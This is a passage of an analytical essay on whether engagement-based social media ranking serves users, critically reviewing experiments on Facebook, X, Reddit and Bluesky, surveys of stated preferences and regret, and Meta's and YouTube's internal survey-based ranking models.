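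A new feed can seem worse simply because it is unfamiliar, and a long experiment gives people time to get used to it. But the surveys did not cover the full six months. The feeds began changing between early September and late October 2024, and the final survey took place in mid-January 2025, when participants had used the new rankings for about three to four and a half months. Only 3,739 of the 9,386 participants completed that survey. Dropout rates were similar across the feeds, which makes it less likely that dropouts created a false difference between the groups.

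### What happened to time use

If platforms rank for engagement, replacing their ranking should reduce it. Participants spent about 7 percent less time on Facebook and 11 percent less on Reddit, but 11 percent more on X. The absolute changes were small because participants used the platforms only briefly each day on desktop. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform may not have found the best available balance between its own interests and society's. If a ranking designed to reduce hostility also holds people's attention longer, X could in principle have both less hostility and more engagement.

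The headline figures probably cover only the two bridging rankings, not all five rankings. They are within 0.001 minutes a day of the figures for those two on every platform. Such a close match would be odd if the other three had counted equally, since Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute. A simple average of the five gives −0.29 minutes for Facebook, −0.12 for Reddit and +0.13 for X.

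The likely cause is that the statistical model matches participants who joined on the same day and are the same number of days into the experiment on the same date. For most of the comparison group, the count of days begins in September, when the two bridging rankings started. The other three rankings started a month later, so most people with those rankings would have had nobody to be compared with. The separate estimates for each ranking avoid this problem, and four of the five still show an increase on X, although only two of those increases are significant.

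Some of the increase in time on X may also have been time moved from Facebook. Facebook time hardly fell among participants who had not used X in the two weeks before the changes, as would be expected if people who used both platforms moved some of their time from Facebook to X. In that case, the increase would show that X had become more attractive relative to Facebook, but not that the new ranking would keep people on X longer if X alone adopted it. Prosocial Ranking Challenge says the team does not know why the platforms differed.

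People given the Challenging Stereotypes ranking reported worse experiences, but they liked, shared and otherwise reacted more, by about 0.64 actions a day across the three platforms, or 11 percent. Nearly all of the increase came from X. A platform that judged the ranking by reactions instead of the experience survey would have counted it as an improvement rather than rejecting it. This is one ranking out of five, and people may react to a surprising political post because they find it worthwhile. Still, the result shows reactions and reported experience moving in opposite directions after a deliberate change to the feed, which an audit cannot show.

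### Enjoyment of three feeds on Bluesky

Brady and colleagues had more control than researchers who modify an existing feed, because they wrote all three rankings themselves. Their engagement feed took the posts with the most reactions across Bluesky in the past day and week, then selected those most similar to posts the user had engaged with before. The newest-first feed was the comparison. The "diversified extremity" feed was meant to reduce the influence of a small number of extreme users.

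That third feed still ranked posts by predicted engagement, but adjusted the score only for posts about politics and social issues. Among those, it subtracted points for toxic posts and for posts by "super posters", people who had posted more than five times in 24 hours, and added points for constructive posts. The penalty for toxic posts is a judgment about content, so Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) is wrong to describe the feed as merely turning down the loudest accounts without any such judgment. As expected from that penalty, the feed contained fewer toxic posts.

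According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 percent before the 2024 election and nearly 80 percent after it, relative to the newest-first feed. Kellogg Insight puts the post-election increase in political posts at 57.3 percent, so the higher figure may apply mainly to outrage. A referee for Brady and colleagues' paper remarked that this kind of result is only a check on what the algorithm does, not an effect on people.

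The experiment helps explain where the unwanted posts might come from. Hardly anyone in it engaged with toxic or highly emotional political posts, and users with the engagement feed did not engage with them more than others did. These posts reached them anyway because other people had reacted. Posts from outside a user's network were also more toxic than those from inside it, with peaks of 15.8 and 10.0 percent respectively. This resembles the earlier account of unusually active users influencing what everyone else sees. Someone's feed can fill with outrage even if they never click on it, so impulsive clicking is not needed to explain the mismatch.

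The clearest finding on polarization is that participants with the engagement feed thought their network was more hostile towards the other party, especially after the election. A person can come to believe this without becoming more hostile. Participants also underestimated how acceptable other people found toxic posts. Brady suggests that they saw many people objecting to such posts and concluded that their network disapproved.

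The supplement to Brady and colleagues' paper contains two scales of enjoyment. One covers the platform, with statements such as "My overall experience on BlueSky is positive and fulfilling", and the other covers the posts, with questions about whether they were interesting, relevant and attention-grabbing. After the election, participants with the diversified feed reported enjoying the platform more than those with the engagement feed. If enjoyment is the target, this is evidence that engagement ranking falls short, because another ranking the researchers tested did better.

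This result is tentative. The researchers listed enjoyment among their exploratory outcomes. Two scales, two periods and three feeds allow twelve comparisons between feeds, and one or more could favour the diversified feed by chance. The reported advantage is over the engagement feed, so it doesn't show that people enjoyed the diversified feed more than the newest-first one. Bluesky's users also lean left, and people who would enjoy a more combative feed may have been on other platforms.

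Bluesky also changed a great deal during the study. Total activity grew more than tenfold between August and December 2024, partly because people were leaving X, and a sample of newer users posted slightly more moral outrage than established ones. The advantage in enjoyment may have appeared only after the election because the engagement feed had become much more political by then. This explanation fits the Twitter audit, where the engagement feed did worse only on political tweets, but it remains a guess because nobody varied the amount of political content separately.

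Brady told Kellogg Insight that people did not leave the diversified feed out of boredom. The experiment could not test this properly, because the instructions required participants to log in twice a day and engage at least three times a week, so even those who were bored had a reason to stay. This requirement affects the enjoyment scores less, since participants could give a feed a low rating while continuing to use it.

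### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues made a simpler change that did reduce engagement. For six weeks, their browser extension hid toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group of users on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements, and what they wrote themselves became less toxic. A company that earns money from advertising therefore has a reason to leave toxic posts in the feed.

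This seems to conflict with the increase in time on X when Stray and colleagues moved toxic posts down. But hiding posts leaves less to read, whereas moving them down puts other posts in their place, which may hold people's attention just as well. Stray and colleagues' version also promoted constructive posts. Piccardi and colleagues likewise rearranged posts without removing any, and found no significant change in the rates at which people liked and reposted them. So whether a platform loses engagement by showing less hostility may depend on what it shows instead.

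A fall in engagement could mean that users lost something they valued. Someone who enjoys arguments, for example, may find a polite feed dull and leave sooner. The fall could also mean that toxic posts had kept people reading when they would rather have stopped, like the moreish content in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Both explanations predict shorter visits, so time use cannot distinguish between them.

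Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues therefore ran a separate survey experiment to examine welfare, or how well off the content leaves people. It suggested that toxic content attracts people by arousing their curiosity, and that engagement and welfare are not necessarily aligned. People can be curious about content they would not ask to see more of. A platform therefore cannot assume that users are worse off when they spend less time on it, but the experiment does not establish that hiding toxic posts made them better off.

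### Separate outcomes, and a ranking nobody tested

Polarization and users' valuation of a feed can move in the same direction or in opposite directions. Add News reduced polarization but worsened people's reported experiences. The bridging ranking that demoted toxic posts also reduced polarization, with no detectable change in experience. The Twitter audit's stated-preference feed suited people better but did not greatly reduce attacks on the other party. A platform that wants less hostility and more satisfied users therefore has to measure both.

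Guess and colleagues' null result is therefore not evidence that Facebook's ranking served users as well as a newest-first feed would have. Similarly, Piccardi and colleagues could make people feel warmer towards their opponents with a feed those people would not have chosen.

In Stray and colleagues' experiment, users reported slightly better experiences with the platforms' usual feeds than with some of the alternatives tested. The researchers designed four of the five alternatives to reduce polarization and the fifth to increase people's knowledge of the news. Because none was designed to improve users' experience, the usual feeds' small advantage doesn't show that engagement is a good measure of what users want.

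None of the rankings in these experiments was built to maximize stated preference. Diverse Approval came closest, because it selected for posts that people would find "valuable, interesting, and engaging". But a language model estimated this for an average Democrat and an average Republican rather than for the person reading the feed, and the team did not systematically check its estimates. Brady and colleagues' diversified feed still relied mainly on predicted engagement, so the improvement in enjoyment came from adjusting the proxy rather than replacing it.

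In a direct test, researchers would ask a sample of users which posts they want to see, train a model to predict their answers, and randomly assign other users to a feed ranked either by those predictions or by predicted engagement. After several months, they would ask both groups about posts from their feeds and about the feed as a whole. They could also measure polarization, but the comparison would not depend on it. Platforms have the data and the users to run such a test, and some of their internal experiments, described later, come closer to it than any outside study.

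## What people say they want and what they regret

Outside researchers cannot rank a whole platform by its users' answers, but they have asked people what ought to spread on social media, what kinds of news they want, which articles they would ideally read, which videos they regret and whether they want to spend less time on an app. Answers are better evidence about ranking the more closely the questions relate to particular posts that a person saw. An opinion about posts in general may concern posts that never reach the person's feed, and someone who regrets a whole evening on an app might have regretted it regardless of the order of the posts.

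### What people think should spread

For *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content*, Rathje, Robertson and colleagues (2023) surveyed 511 Americans, a sample that matched the US population in age, gender and race or ethnicity. For each of several categories of content, participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that such content goes viral and how strongly they agreed that it should.

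Participants thought that divisive content, moral outrage, negative content, misinformation and posts that stir up intense emotions were likely to go viral but should not. They thought the opposite about accurate, nuanced and educational content. In *Guilty as Charged*, an Association for Psychological Science interview about the survey, Steve Rathje describes the gap between what people think goes viral and what they think should as very large, and the differences between the parties as very small. Republicans were slightly less concerned about misinformation and conspiracy theories, and Democrats thought that slightly more negative content goes viral.

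People agree partly because of the labels. Hardly anyone would say that misinformation should spread, and even people who share false stories can object to misinformation, because they believe the stories are true. Someone who reposts an attack on a politician may see it as accurate rather than divisive. People may therefore dislike divisive content in general and still want to see many of the posts that count as divisive. When Milli and colleagues built feeds from people's answers about actual tweets, attacks on the other political side were about as common as under Twitter's own ranking.

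The survey also asked what should spread to everyone, which is different from what someone wants to see. A woman may enjoy celebrity scandals but think platforms should not push them at other people. Her answer would describe her view of a good platform but be a poor guide to ranking her own feed. Rathje explained the survey by noting that Facebook says its ranking shows people what they want to see, and that many people infer public demand for divisive posts from how widely they spread. The answers count against that inference, since most people across the parties say they don't want such posts to spread.

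Rathje and Van Bavel (2025), in *The Psychology of Virality*, call it a paradox that widely shared content is often not widely liked. They consider several explanations. People may want divisive content without knowing or admitting it. They may share posts they dislike to win approval, or dwell on them because they can't look away. Or a few enthusiasts may do most of the sharing. Rathje and Van Bavel cite an estimate that 0.1 percent of Twitter users share about 80 percent of the misinformation on the platform.

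If a few enthusiasts account for the gap between engagement and stated preferences, nobody has to be acting against their own stated preferences. Suppose that 3 out of 100 users enjoy hostile posts and repost 40 each in a week, while the other 97 dislike them and each repost one friendly post. Hostile posts then get 120 of the 217 reposts, although most users dislike them and everyone has shared only what they like. A model that accurately predicted each person's own reactions would show hostile posts only to the three users who enjoy them.

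The number of likes a post gets can hide this pattern. One study that Rathje and Van Bavel review found that hostile tweets got more likes than others but fewer likes per retweet, and that people who judged the tweets disapproved more of those with fewer likes per retweet. A platform could calculate this ratio without a survey, but researchers need both behaviour and survey answers from the same people to find out whether they engage with what they say they don't want.

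### Reactions and coins from the same people

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied Americans aged 18 to 24 who used social media for news at least a few times a week. Each participant had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts, with a timer on the screen and instructions to react instinctively.

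The researchers classed four of the posts as low quality. One came from an outlet that scored poorly with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. Another promoted a conspiracy theory, and two came from strongly partisan sources, one on each side. The other four posts came from a reliable outlet, a fact-checker and two non-political science sources.

Participants then saw eight other posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them based on how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed. Kim and colleagues recorded a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news in the first task but gave that kind of content one coin or none in the second.

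The researchers regarded the gap's existence as established, so they did not set out to measure how common it was. They excluded the four people who did not show it, but their recruitment figures imply that 34 of the 38 people who passed the other checks (89 percent) had a gap.

A rate that high doesn't require any special attraction to low-quality news, because half of the posts in the mock feed were of low quality. Someone who reacted to two posts at random would have a 79 percent chance of picking at least one low-quality post, and someone who reacted to three would have a 93 percent chance.

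The coin limit may also have been lenient. A participant who spread her ten coins as evenly as possible over the eight posts would give one coin to six posts and two coins to the other two. If Kim and colleagues applied the limit to each kind of post separately, they would have counted her as wanting to avoid at least two kinds of low-quality news, although she had expressed almost no preference. If they applied it to all the low-quality posts together, the test was much stricter, because an even split would give those posts five coins. Their description fits either reading, so it is unclear which test the 89 percent reflects.

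Twenty of the people with a gap completed a usable interview. As a group, they had given significantly more coins to high-quality posts but had not engaged with them significantly more. Kim and colleagues had selected these people for reacting to content they gave few coins, so this result largely follows from the selection.

### How participants explained the gap

The participants mostly blamed the platforms. They said that controversy attracts reactions, that platforms earn money from those reactions, and that highly opinionated users react more and so have more influence over what everyone sees. These are reasons an engagement-ranked feed might differ from what people want, but they don't explain why the participants themselves had reacted to low-quality posts in a mock feed that no algorithm had personalized.

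One participant liked a single conspiracy post and then got a flood of similar posts. This experience suggests how engagement signals can diverge from what an individual wants. The like may have been sincere, or a sign of curiosity, without being a request for more. A ranking system that treats it as a request makes an error even if the user has no regrets about the original post.

In the interviews, participants also arranged posts from a set of 15 into an ideal feed for one of three invented users: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. Kim and colleagues compared these feeds with a ranking of the same posts by total engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled that ranking less than random selections did. Eleven participants mentioned trustworthiness or accuracy as a goal, and only five mentioned entertainment.

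But the participants were choosing for invented users, which Kim and colleagues used so that people would worry less about how their own tastes looked. The method could also encourage them to choose what is good for a young person over what that person would enjoy. One participant left out a dark story, explaining, "I don't think they need to deal with something like this." A considerate parent might edit a child's feed this way, but few people edit their own like that. The engagement-ranked list was also the same for everyone, so it is a poor stand-in for a feed that predicts each reader's reactions.

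Four participants produced feeds much like the engagement-ranked one. Two did so deliberately, and one of them explained that a company's goal is to keep people on its site. The other two wanted a trustworthy and educational feed but could not tell which outlets were reliable, so they promoted attention-grabbing posts by mistake. If a platform had asked these two about each post, their answers might have contradicted their stated goal. Ranking by those answers would then have shown them posts they approved of, but not the trustworthy and educational feed they wanted.

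### Recommendations for who people want to be

To test whether people are better off when a system follows their stated preferences, researchers have to build such a system and let people use it. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) did this on a small scale in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, recommending one news article to each person.

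Khambatta and colleagues first showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles. Participants rated how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read each article. For example, someone might be drawn to a sensational political opinion piece but wish she preferred careful reporting. Participants also indicated which articles they were inclined to read immediately and which they would save for later. The researchers used these reactions to train one set of models to predict the "actual" ratings and another to predict the "ideal" ones.

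The main experiment had 6,488 new participants. Each reacted to 42 of the posts, and the system then recommended one of the remaining ten articles. Depending on the group, this was the article with the highest predicted "actual" rating, the one with the highest predicted "ideal" rating, or one picked at random. Participants could choose to read the recommended article or let the researchers pick one of the ten at random. Everyone then read the recommended article regardless of their choice, so that the researchers could compare reactions from all participants, not just those who chose it.

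The table shows the main results for the 2,504 people to whom the two kinds of model would have recommended different articles. All figures except those in the first row are averages on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Recommended by "actual" preference | Recommended by "ideal" preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Liked reading it | 4.12 | 3.77 |
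| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Likely to use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People who got the "ideal" recommendation were also willing to pay about 19 percent more a month for the service. Khambatta and colleagues had registered 11 predictions in advance, and the results supported 10. The exception was that people would be more likely to read similar articles in future after an "actual" recommendation.

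The "actual" recommendations fell short if the goal is to leave people feeling better off. Unlike the stated-preference feed in the Twitter audit, the alternative was practical for a platform to run, because the models Khambatta and colleagues built required no ratings from new users once trained.

However, the experiment doesn't show partial or overall divergence, because both kinds of personalized recommendation did significantly better than random ones on every outcome, including whether people felt better off. Following "actual" preferences brought people closer to the target than random recommendations did, but not as close as following their ideals.

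The results in the table also leave out everyone whose two preferences agreed. If the three groups were about equal in size, the two kinds of model chose different articles for roughly 58 percent of people in the two personalized groups. Including the rest would then shrink the difference in how often people chose the article from 12 percentage points to about 7. With more than ten articles to choose from, the models would probably have agreed less often.

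### Better off by whose standard

Participants enjoyed the "actual" recommendations more, so the experiment does not establish that the "ideal" ones were better for them overall. Someone who opens an app to be entertained after a long day could reasonably object to being offered pension advice. The "ideal" models were more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the "actual" models were more likely to recommend an article about a paternity scandal. The phrase "better off" fits finance tips almost by definition. People may have rated the tips highly because such articles are supposed to be useful, and nobody checked whether anyone followed the advice.

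A single article is also different from a feed. One set of finance tips may be worthwhile, but a tenth in a row probably isn't, and an evening of self-improvement articles might leave people less inclined to come back. People's slightly higher intention to use the service again is encouraging, but they stated it minutes after reading one article.

Both sets of models learned from survey answers, so the experiment compares two kinds of stated preference rather than stated preference with engagement. People chose the recommended article more often when the "actual" models picked it, which makes those models a plausible substitute for engagement ranking. But a system trained on clicks might favour posts that people wouldn't admit to wanting even when asked about their "actual" preferences. If so, the experiment could understate what people lose from engagement ranking.

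Higher satisfaction doesn't always reduce engagement. Rathje and Van Bavel describe field experiments in which people who unfollowed highly partisan influencers felt better about their feeds and engaged no less. The experiments changed whom people followed, not the ranking, so they don't show that a different ranking would have the same effect. But they do suggest that some of what people dislike in their feeds comes from accounts they chose to follow.

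### Videos people wish they had not seen

Regret about a particular item is less vague than "better off", because the person can identify something she would rather not have watched. Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, published its *YouTube Regrets Report* in July 2021. For the study, 37,380 volunteers installed a browser extension that let them report YouTube videos they regretted watching. Between July 2020 and May 2021, they sent in 3,362 reports from 91 countries.

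YouTube had recommended 71 percent of the videos that volunteers reported regretting, according to The Next Web's *YouTube recommends videos that violate the platform’s own policies, study finds* (2021). This figure alone doesn't show whether recommendations cause regret. If 71 percent of all the videos the volunteers watched were recommended, recommended videos would make up 71 percent of the regrets even if they were no worse than others.

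The Daily Dot's (2021) other figure is more useful because it accounts for how much people watched. Volunteers were 40 percent more likely to report regretting a video YouTube recommended than one they had searched for.

We would expect a difference in that direction from almost any recommender, because a person who searches for a video has already said what she wants, while a recommendation is a guess. Even a recommender that ranked by predicted satisfaction would probably produce more regret than a search box. To learn whether ranking by engagement contributes to the regret, researchers would have to compare recommendations based on engagement with recommendations based on something else.

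The volunteers also selected themselves at two stages. First, they chose to install the extension, which Mozilla presented as part of an investigation into the harm that YouTube's algorithm can do, so people with no complaints had little reason to join. Then, according to Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets*, only 1,662 volunteers, about 4 percent, reported anything, and they averaged two reports each. The other 96 percent may have had no regrets, or they may have forgotten about the extension.

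This makes it impossible to estimate how common regret is on YouTube. Some volunteers may have reported every video that annoyed them, while thousands of others regretted videos without reporting them. The comparison between recommended and searched videos is less vulnerable to this problem because the same volunteers watched both. But people who had joined a campaign about recommendations were probably more alert to a bad recommendation than to a bad search result, which they may have blamed on themselves.

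Volunteers also often reported something other than regret in the everyday sense. Mozilla's researchers, with assistants from the University of Exeter, checked the videos against YouTube's own rules and found that misinformation, particularly about COVID-19, was the most common type of violation. Other large categories were violent content, hate speech and scams. Someone can report a video about a false cure because she thinks it is dangerous to other people, even if watching it did her no harm. Such a report resembles the opinions that Rathje and colleagues collected about what should spread, except that it concerns a video the person actually encountered.

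The rate of reports was 60 percent higher in countries where English is not a primary language. Engagement ranking could be responsible if it performs worse with less data, but YouTube may also have been slower to remove rule-breaking videos in other languages. If slower removal was the cause, a ranking based on stated preferences would have the same videos to choose from.

Most of these problems would disappear if researchers asked a random sample of viewers about a random sample of the videos they had watched. The results would then include people with nothing to complain about, and researchers could compare how often viewers regretted videos they had watched for the same length of time. Regret about a video watched to the end would be a clear example of engagement diverging from what a person wants, unlike a report of a video closed after five seconds.

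### Time people would rather not have spent

People can also regret the time they spend on an app without being able to name a post they would remove. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) studied this in *Digital Addiction*, a randomized experiment with smartphone users. They paid some participants to use social media less for a limited period and offered some a tool for limiting their own future screen time.

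People who were paid to use social media less continued to use it less after the payments ended, which suggests that they had used it partly out of habit. A tool that let people limit their own use also reduced it substantially, suggesting that they had been using the apps more than they wanted. Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use.

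This is stronger evidence of unwanted use than a survey answer, because people accepted a real restriction on themselves. It fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model, but it doesn't show that the apps make people worse off overall. In the earlier example with q and p both at 0.5, a third of the items in each visit are excess, yet the user still gains from the visit as a whole.

Rathje and Van Bavel compare such overuse to smoking. About 70 percent of smokers say they would like to quit, so it would be a mistake to infer from their purchases that they want to smoke. The comparison is a good argument against treating time spent as a measure of what people want, but it doesn't show that ranking causes the overuse, since products such as cigarettes can be addictive without a ranking algorithm.

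Allcott and colleagues did not change how the apps ranked posts. Someone who checks her phone whenever she is bored would probably do so with a newest-first feed too, and notifications or messages from friends can prompt her to open an app before she sees any ranked posts. Guess and colleagues did change the ranking, and people spent less time on the apps, but that result doesn't show whether they had wanted to spend the time they gave up.

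An experiment could combine the two designs by assigning people to different rankings and letting everyone set limits on their own use. If people with the engagement-ranked feed chose to cut a larger share of their time, the ranking would be causing some of the overuse. If both groups cut the same share, the cause would more likely be habit or some other feature of the app.

People can even regret that a platform exists. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. If other students stayed on the platform, the average student wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. By the usual economic reasoning, the apps were worth something to their users.

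When the question was about everyone leaving at once, the average student was instead willing to pay $28 for everyone, including themselves, to be off TikTok, and $10 for Instagram. Taken at face value, the two TikTok figures imply that being the only one without the app was $87 worse than nobody having it. Many students apparently used the platforms to avoid missing out on what their friends were doing there, and would have preferred that nobody used them.

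This weakens the case for treating return visits as evidence of value, even when habit plays no part. A student may open TikTok every day because she would otherwise be left out, and she may be right that each visit is worthwhile. Her visits show that she is better off using TikTok than staying off it while others use it, but not that the platform has improved her life.

This kind of social pressure could arise with any ranking, including a newest-first feed, if enough of her friends used the app. Better ranking might make the posts more enjoyable without removing the pressure to see them. It could also make it harder for her to leave on her own, because the friends who stayed would have more to talk about.

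## What platforms learned from their own surveys

Platforms can ask a random sample of users about a video they have just watched, compare the answers with what those users did, and then change the ranking for millions of people. But outsiders learn the results only when a company publishes them or someone leaks them, and they can rarely check the figures. Companies also have little reason to announce experiments that failed.

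### A survey inside Facebook Reels

The most detailed recent account comes from Meta, which in January 2026 described its User True Interest Survey model for Reels, Facebook's short videos. Every day, Meta asks viewers in randomly chosen sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" and collects thousands of answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta says it asks because models trained only on likes, shares and watch time favour videos with high short-term value and miss the interests that matter in the long run.

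A random survey can reach people who watch without ever tapping a button, but many of them will ignore it. Suppose Facebook asks 1,000 frequent viewers and 1,000 occasional ones whether a video matched their interests. Of the frequent viewers, 200 answer, and 60 percent of those say yes. Only 50 occasional viewers answer, and 20 percent of those say yes. The raw result is 130 out of 250, or 52 percent. To correct for non-response, the company can weight each answer by one divided by the probability that such a viewer responds. Each frequent viewer's answer then counts 5 times and each occasional viewer's 20 times, which lowers the result to 40 percent.

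Meta says it weights the answers for this reason. The correction works only for differences the company can measure. If people who are fed up with Facebook skip the survey more often than equally active people who enjoy it, weights based on activity will not make up for the missing answers.

Facebook collects thousands of survey answers a day, but it still has none for nearly every combination of viewer and video. It uses the survey to train a small model that predicts the missing answers. This model takes the main ranking model's predictions of how a viewer will react to a video, along with some information about the viewer and the video, and learns which combinations go with high survey answers. For example, viewers might give low marks to videos that they watch to the end but rarely click "like" on. The model could then predict a low mark for a similar video, even for a viewer who has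 never seen the survey.

### What the 48.3 percent measures

Meta compared the small model with its earlier rules for inferring people's interests. It reduced viewers' five-point answers to yes or no, then tested how well each method identified the videos that viewers said matched their interests.

| Measure | Earlier rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: of the videos labelled a match, the share viewers called a match | 48.3% | 63.2% |
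| Recall: of the videos viewers called a match, the share labelled a match | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy: the share of all videos labelled correctly | 59.5% | 71.5% |

The 48.3 percent is how often the earlier rules were right when they labelled a video a match, not the share of the feed that users wanted. Social Media Today confuses the two, reporting that Meta's recommendations had achieved only "48.3% alignment with true user interests" and now achieve more than 70 percent. The second figure appears to be accuracy, so the comparison also mixes two measures.

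The three measures together do imply how many of the surveyed videos were matches, provided that Meta calculated them on the same answers:

Share of matches = (1 − accuracy) / (1 + recall/precision − 2 × recall)

By either column of the table, viewers called about 39 percent of the surveyed videos a match, or roughly 393 out of 1,000. Of those 1,000, the earlier rules labelled about 369 as matches, about 178 of them correctly. The survey model labelled about 411, about 260 of them correctly. Viewers did not necessarily dislike the other 61 percent. Meta does not say which answers it counted as a yes, so "a moderate amount" may have counted as a no.

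These figures also show that the earlier rules were a weak standard of comparison. Labelling videos at random would have given a precision of 39 percent, and calling every video a mismatch would have given an accuracy of 61 percent, slightly better than the rules. Meta does not report how well its main ranking score predicted the survey answers, which would be better evidence about engagement ranking. Viewers rated only videos that the ranking had already picked for them, so the survey can't show how good those picks were compared with the rest of the catalogue.

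The survey model relies heavily on predictions of engagement, so behaviour must contain a good deal of information about people's interests. The survey answers show how to interpret that behaviour. A ranking can therefore misjudge what people want by weighting behaviours wrongly, even if a better combination of the same signals would come closer.

### The test on ten million users

Meta then used the survey model in the live ranking. It gave videos with high predicted interest a modest boost and moved down those with low predicted interest. The model also helped select candidate videos at an earlier stage. In tests on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ratings fell by 6.84 percent and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent. Violations of Facebook's content rules fell by 0.34 percent.

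If about 39 percent of videos got high ratings before the change and the 5.4 percent is a relative increase, about 41 percent got them afterwards, or one more well-matched video in every 47. Detecting a difference of that size takes a little over 8,000 answers in each group, by the sample-size formula given earlier, and Facebook could collect that many in days. But Meta gives no margins of error, does not say how long the tests ran and does not define total engagement. Readers therefore cannot check the size of the improvement, just as they cannot check the former X executive's claims about the reply predictor.

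This comes close to the direct test of stated preferences that no outside researcher has run, but the predicted survey answers supplemented the existing ranking instead of replacing it. The survey also asked about users' interests, which is not quite the same as asking what they want to see. A man trying to give up gambling might truthfully answer that a casino video matches his interests a great deal, yet not want to see it. Engineers often overlook this difference. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), for example, assumes, rather than shows, that questionnaire answers directly reflect users' true satisfaction.

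### Asking people whether they will come back

In *Retentive Relevance*, a paper for the 2026 ICWSM conference on social media research, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, also at Meta, asked viewers how likely they were "to return to [platform] to view more posts like this". They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025. Separate surveys asked whether a video matched viewers' interests and whether it was worth their time.

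The researchers then predicted whether each viewer would come back the next day and watch more than a minimal number of videos. Their baseline model used 28 days of past activity, the same day's activity, the viewer's reaction to the video, and facts about the video and the viewer. They added the answers from one survey at a time. The table gives accuracy and the AUC, which is the probability that a model scores a random viewer who returned above a random viewer who did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

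| Information used | Accuracy, all viewers | AUC, all viewers | AUC, viewers with little history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline only | 78.0% | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| Baseline and "likely to return" | 83.0% | 0.860 | 0.700 |
| Baseline and "worth your time" | 78.0% | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| Baseline and "matches your interests" | 78.2% | 0.838 | 0.635 |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference, so people's answers to it contain information about their future behaviour that the record of their past behaviour lacks.

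That information may have little to do with the video. Someone may know she will be back tomorrow because she opens the app every morning, or know she won't because she is about to go camping. The baseline accounts for past habits but not for plans. Return visits are also an uncertain measure of what people want, since habit or the fear of missing out can bring them back. The question is clearly useful to a company that wants people to return, but it is less clear how well it measures stated preference.

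Answers about interests did not help to predict return, which is surprising because Meta says that its model of those answers improved retention (how many users keep coming back). Both results could be true. One answer about one video does little to predict whether someone returns the next day, but slightly better choices across hundreds of videos might still affect whether they do.

Bakhshi and colleagues also tested their question in a live ranking for 14 days. A model predicted how each viewer would answer, and the system boosted videos with a predicted probability above 0.76 and demoted those below 0.38. Sessions per user rose by 0.030 percent, with a margin of error of 0.026 percentage points, and likes rose by 0.169 percent. Signs of displeasure changed more. Taps on "not interested" fell by 2.6 percent and reported content fell by 1.36 percent.

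The new ranking gave people fewer videos they objected to and hardly changed how often they opened the app. The 5.2 percent rise in engagement Meta reports for Reels is about 30 times the rise in likes under this new ranking. The Reels figure may combine several ranking changes or count engagement differently, but the gap is a reason to treat it with caution. The preprint of *Retentive Relevance* (2025) described "substantial improvements" in engagement and retention, but the published abstract omits "substantial". *Retentive Relevance* also acknowledges that its results do not establish any longer-term value to users.

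### Clickbait and valued watch time

Platforms had found much earlier that clicks could mislead them. According to Facebook's *News Feed FYI* (2014), headlines that withhold what an article is about get many clicks, so Facebook showed them to more people and placed them higher. But when Facebook surveyed people, they preferred informative headlines 80 percent of the time. PBS's *Facebook continues to battle click-bait* (2014) reported this as 80 percent of respondents, which is a different claim, since the same person may prefer an informative headline one time and a teasing one another. PBS also noted that people left clickbait articles soon after clicking, so their later behaviour, like the survey, contradicted their clicks.

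According to the Slate article *Who Controls Your Facebook Feed*, Facebook later tested its ranking more directly by showing some users their top-ranked post beside a lower-ranked one and asking which they would rather read. Facebook would say only that the ranking matched people's choices "sometimes". Picking at random would match them half the time, so without a figure we can't tell whether the ranking did better than chance.

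YouTube moved from clicks to watch time in 2012, after learning that people who click on a video may not watch it. But people can also regret videos they watch for a long time, so YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". If viewers watch a video for 10 minutes on average and 30 percent rate it highly, it would have 3 minutes of valued watchtime per viewer. A video watched for only 6 minutes on average would have 4.8 if 80 percent rated it highly.

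Most viewers never fill in a survey, so YouTube trained a model on the answers it had. YouTube's *Recommendations* still lists satisfaction surveys as a signal. In its accounts, YouTube explains why watch time needed correcting but doesn't give the size of the gap between watch time and ratings.

### Facebook without its ranking

A leaked Facebook experiment from February 2018 provides evidence that ranking also serves users. A researcher all but switched off News Feed ranking for 0.05 percent of users. *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 2021) first reported the results. These users hid 50 percent more posts, according to the extracts in Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021). They also interacted less, but Facebook earned more because they scrolled past more advertisements while looking for something interesting.

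The hidden posts are the most useful result, because someone who hides a post has deliberately said she doesn't want it. The 50 percent figure probably overstates the difference, however, because people who scroll further see more posts they might hide. If they saw 20 percent more posts, for example, they would have hidden only 25 percent more per post.

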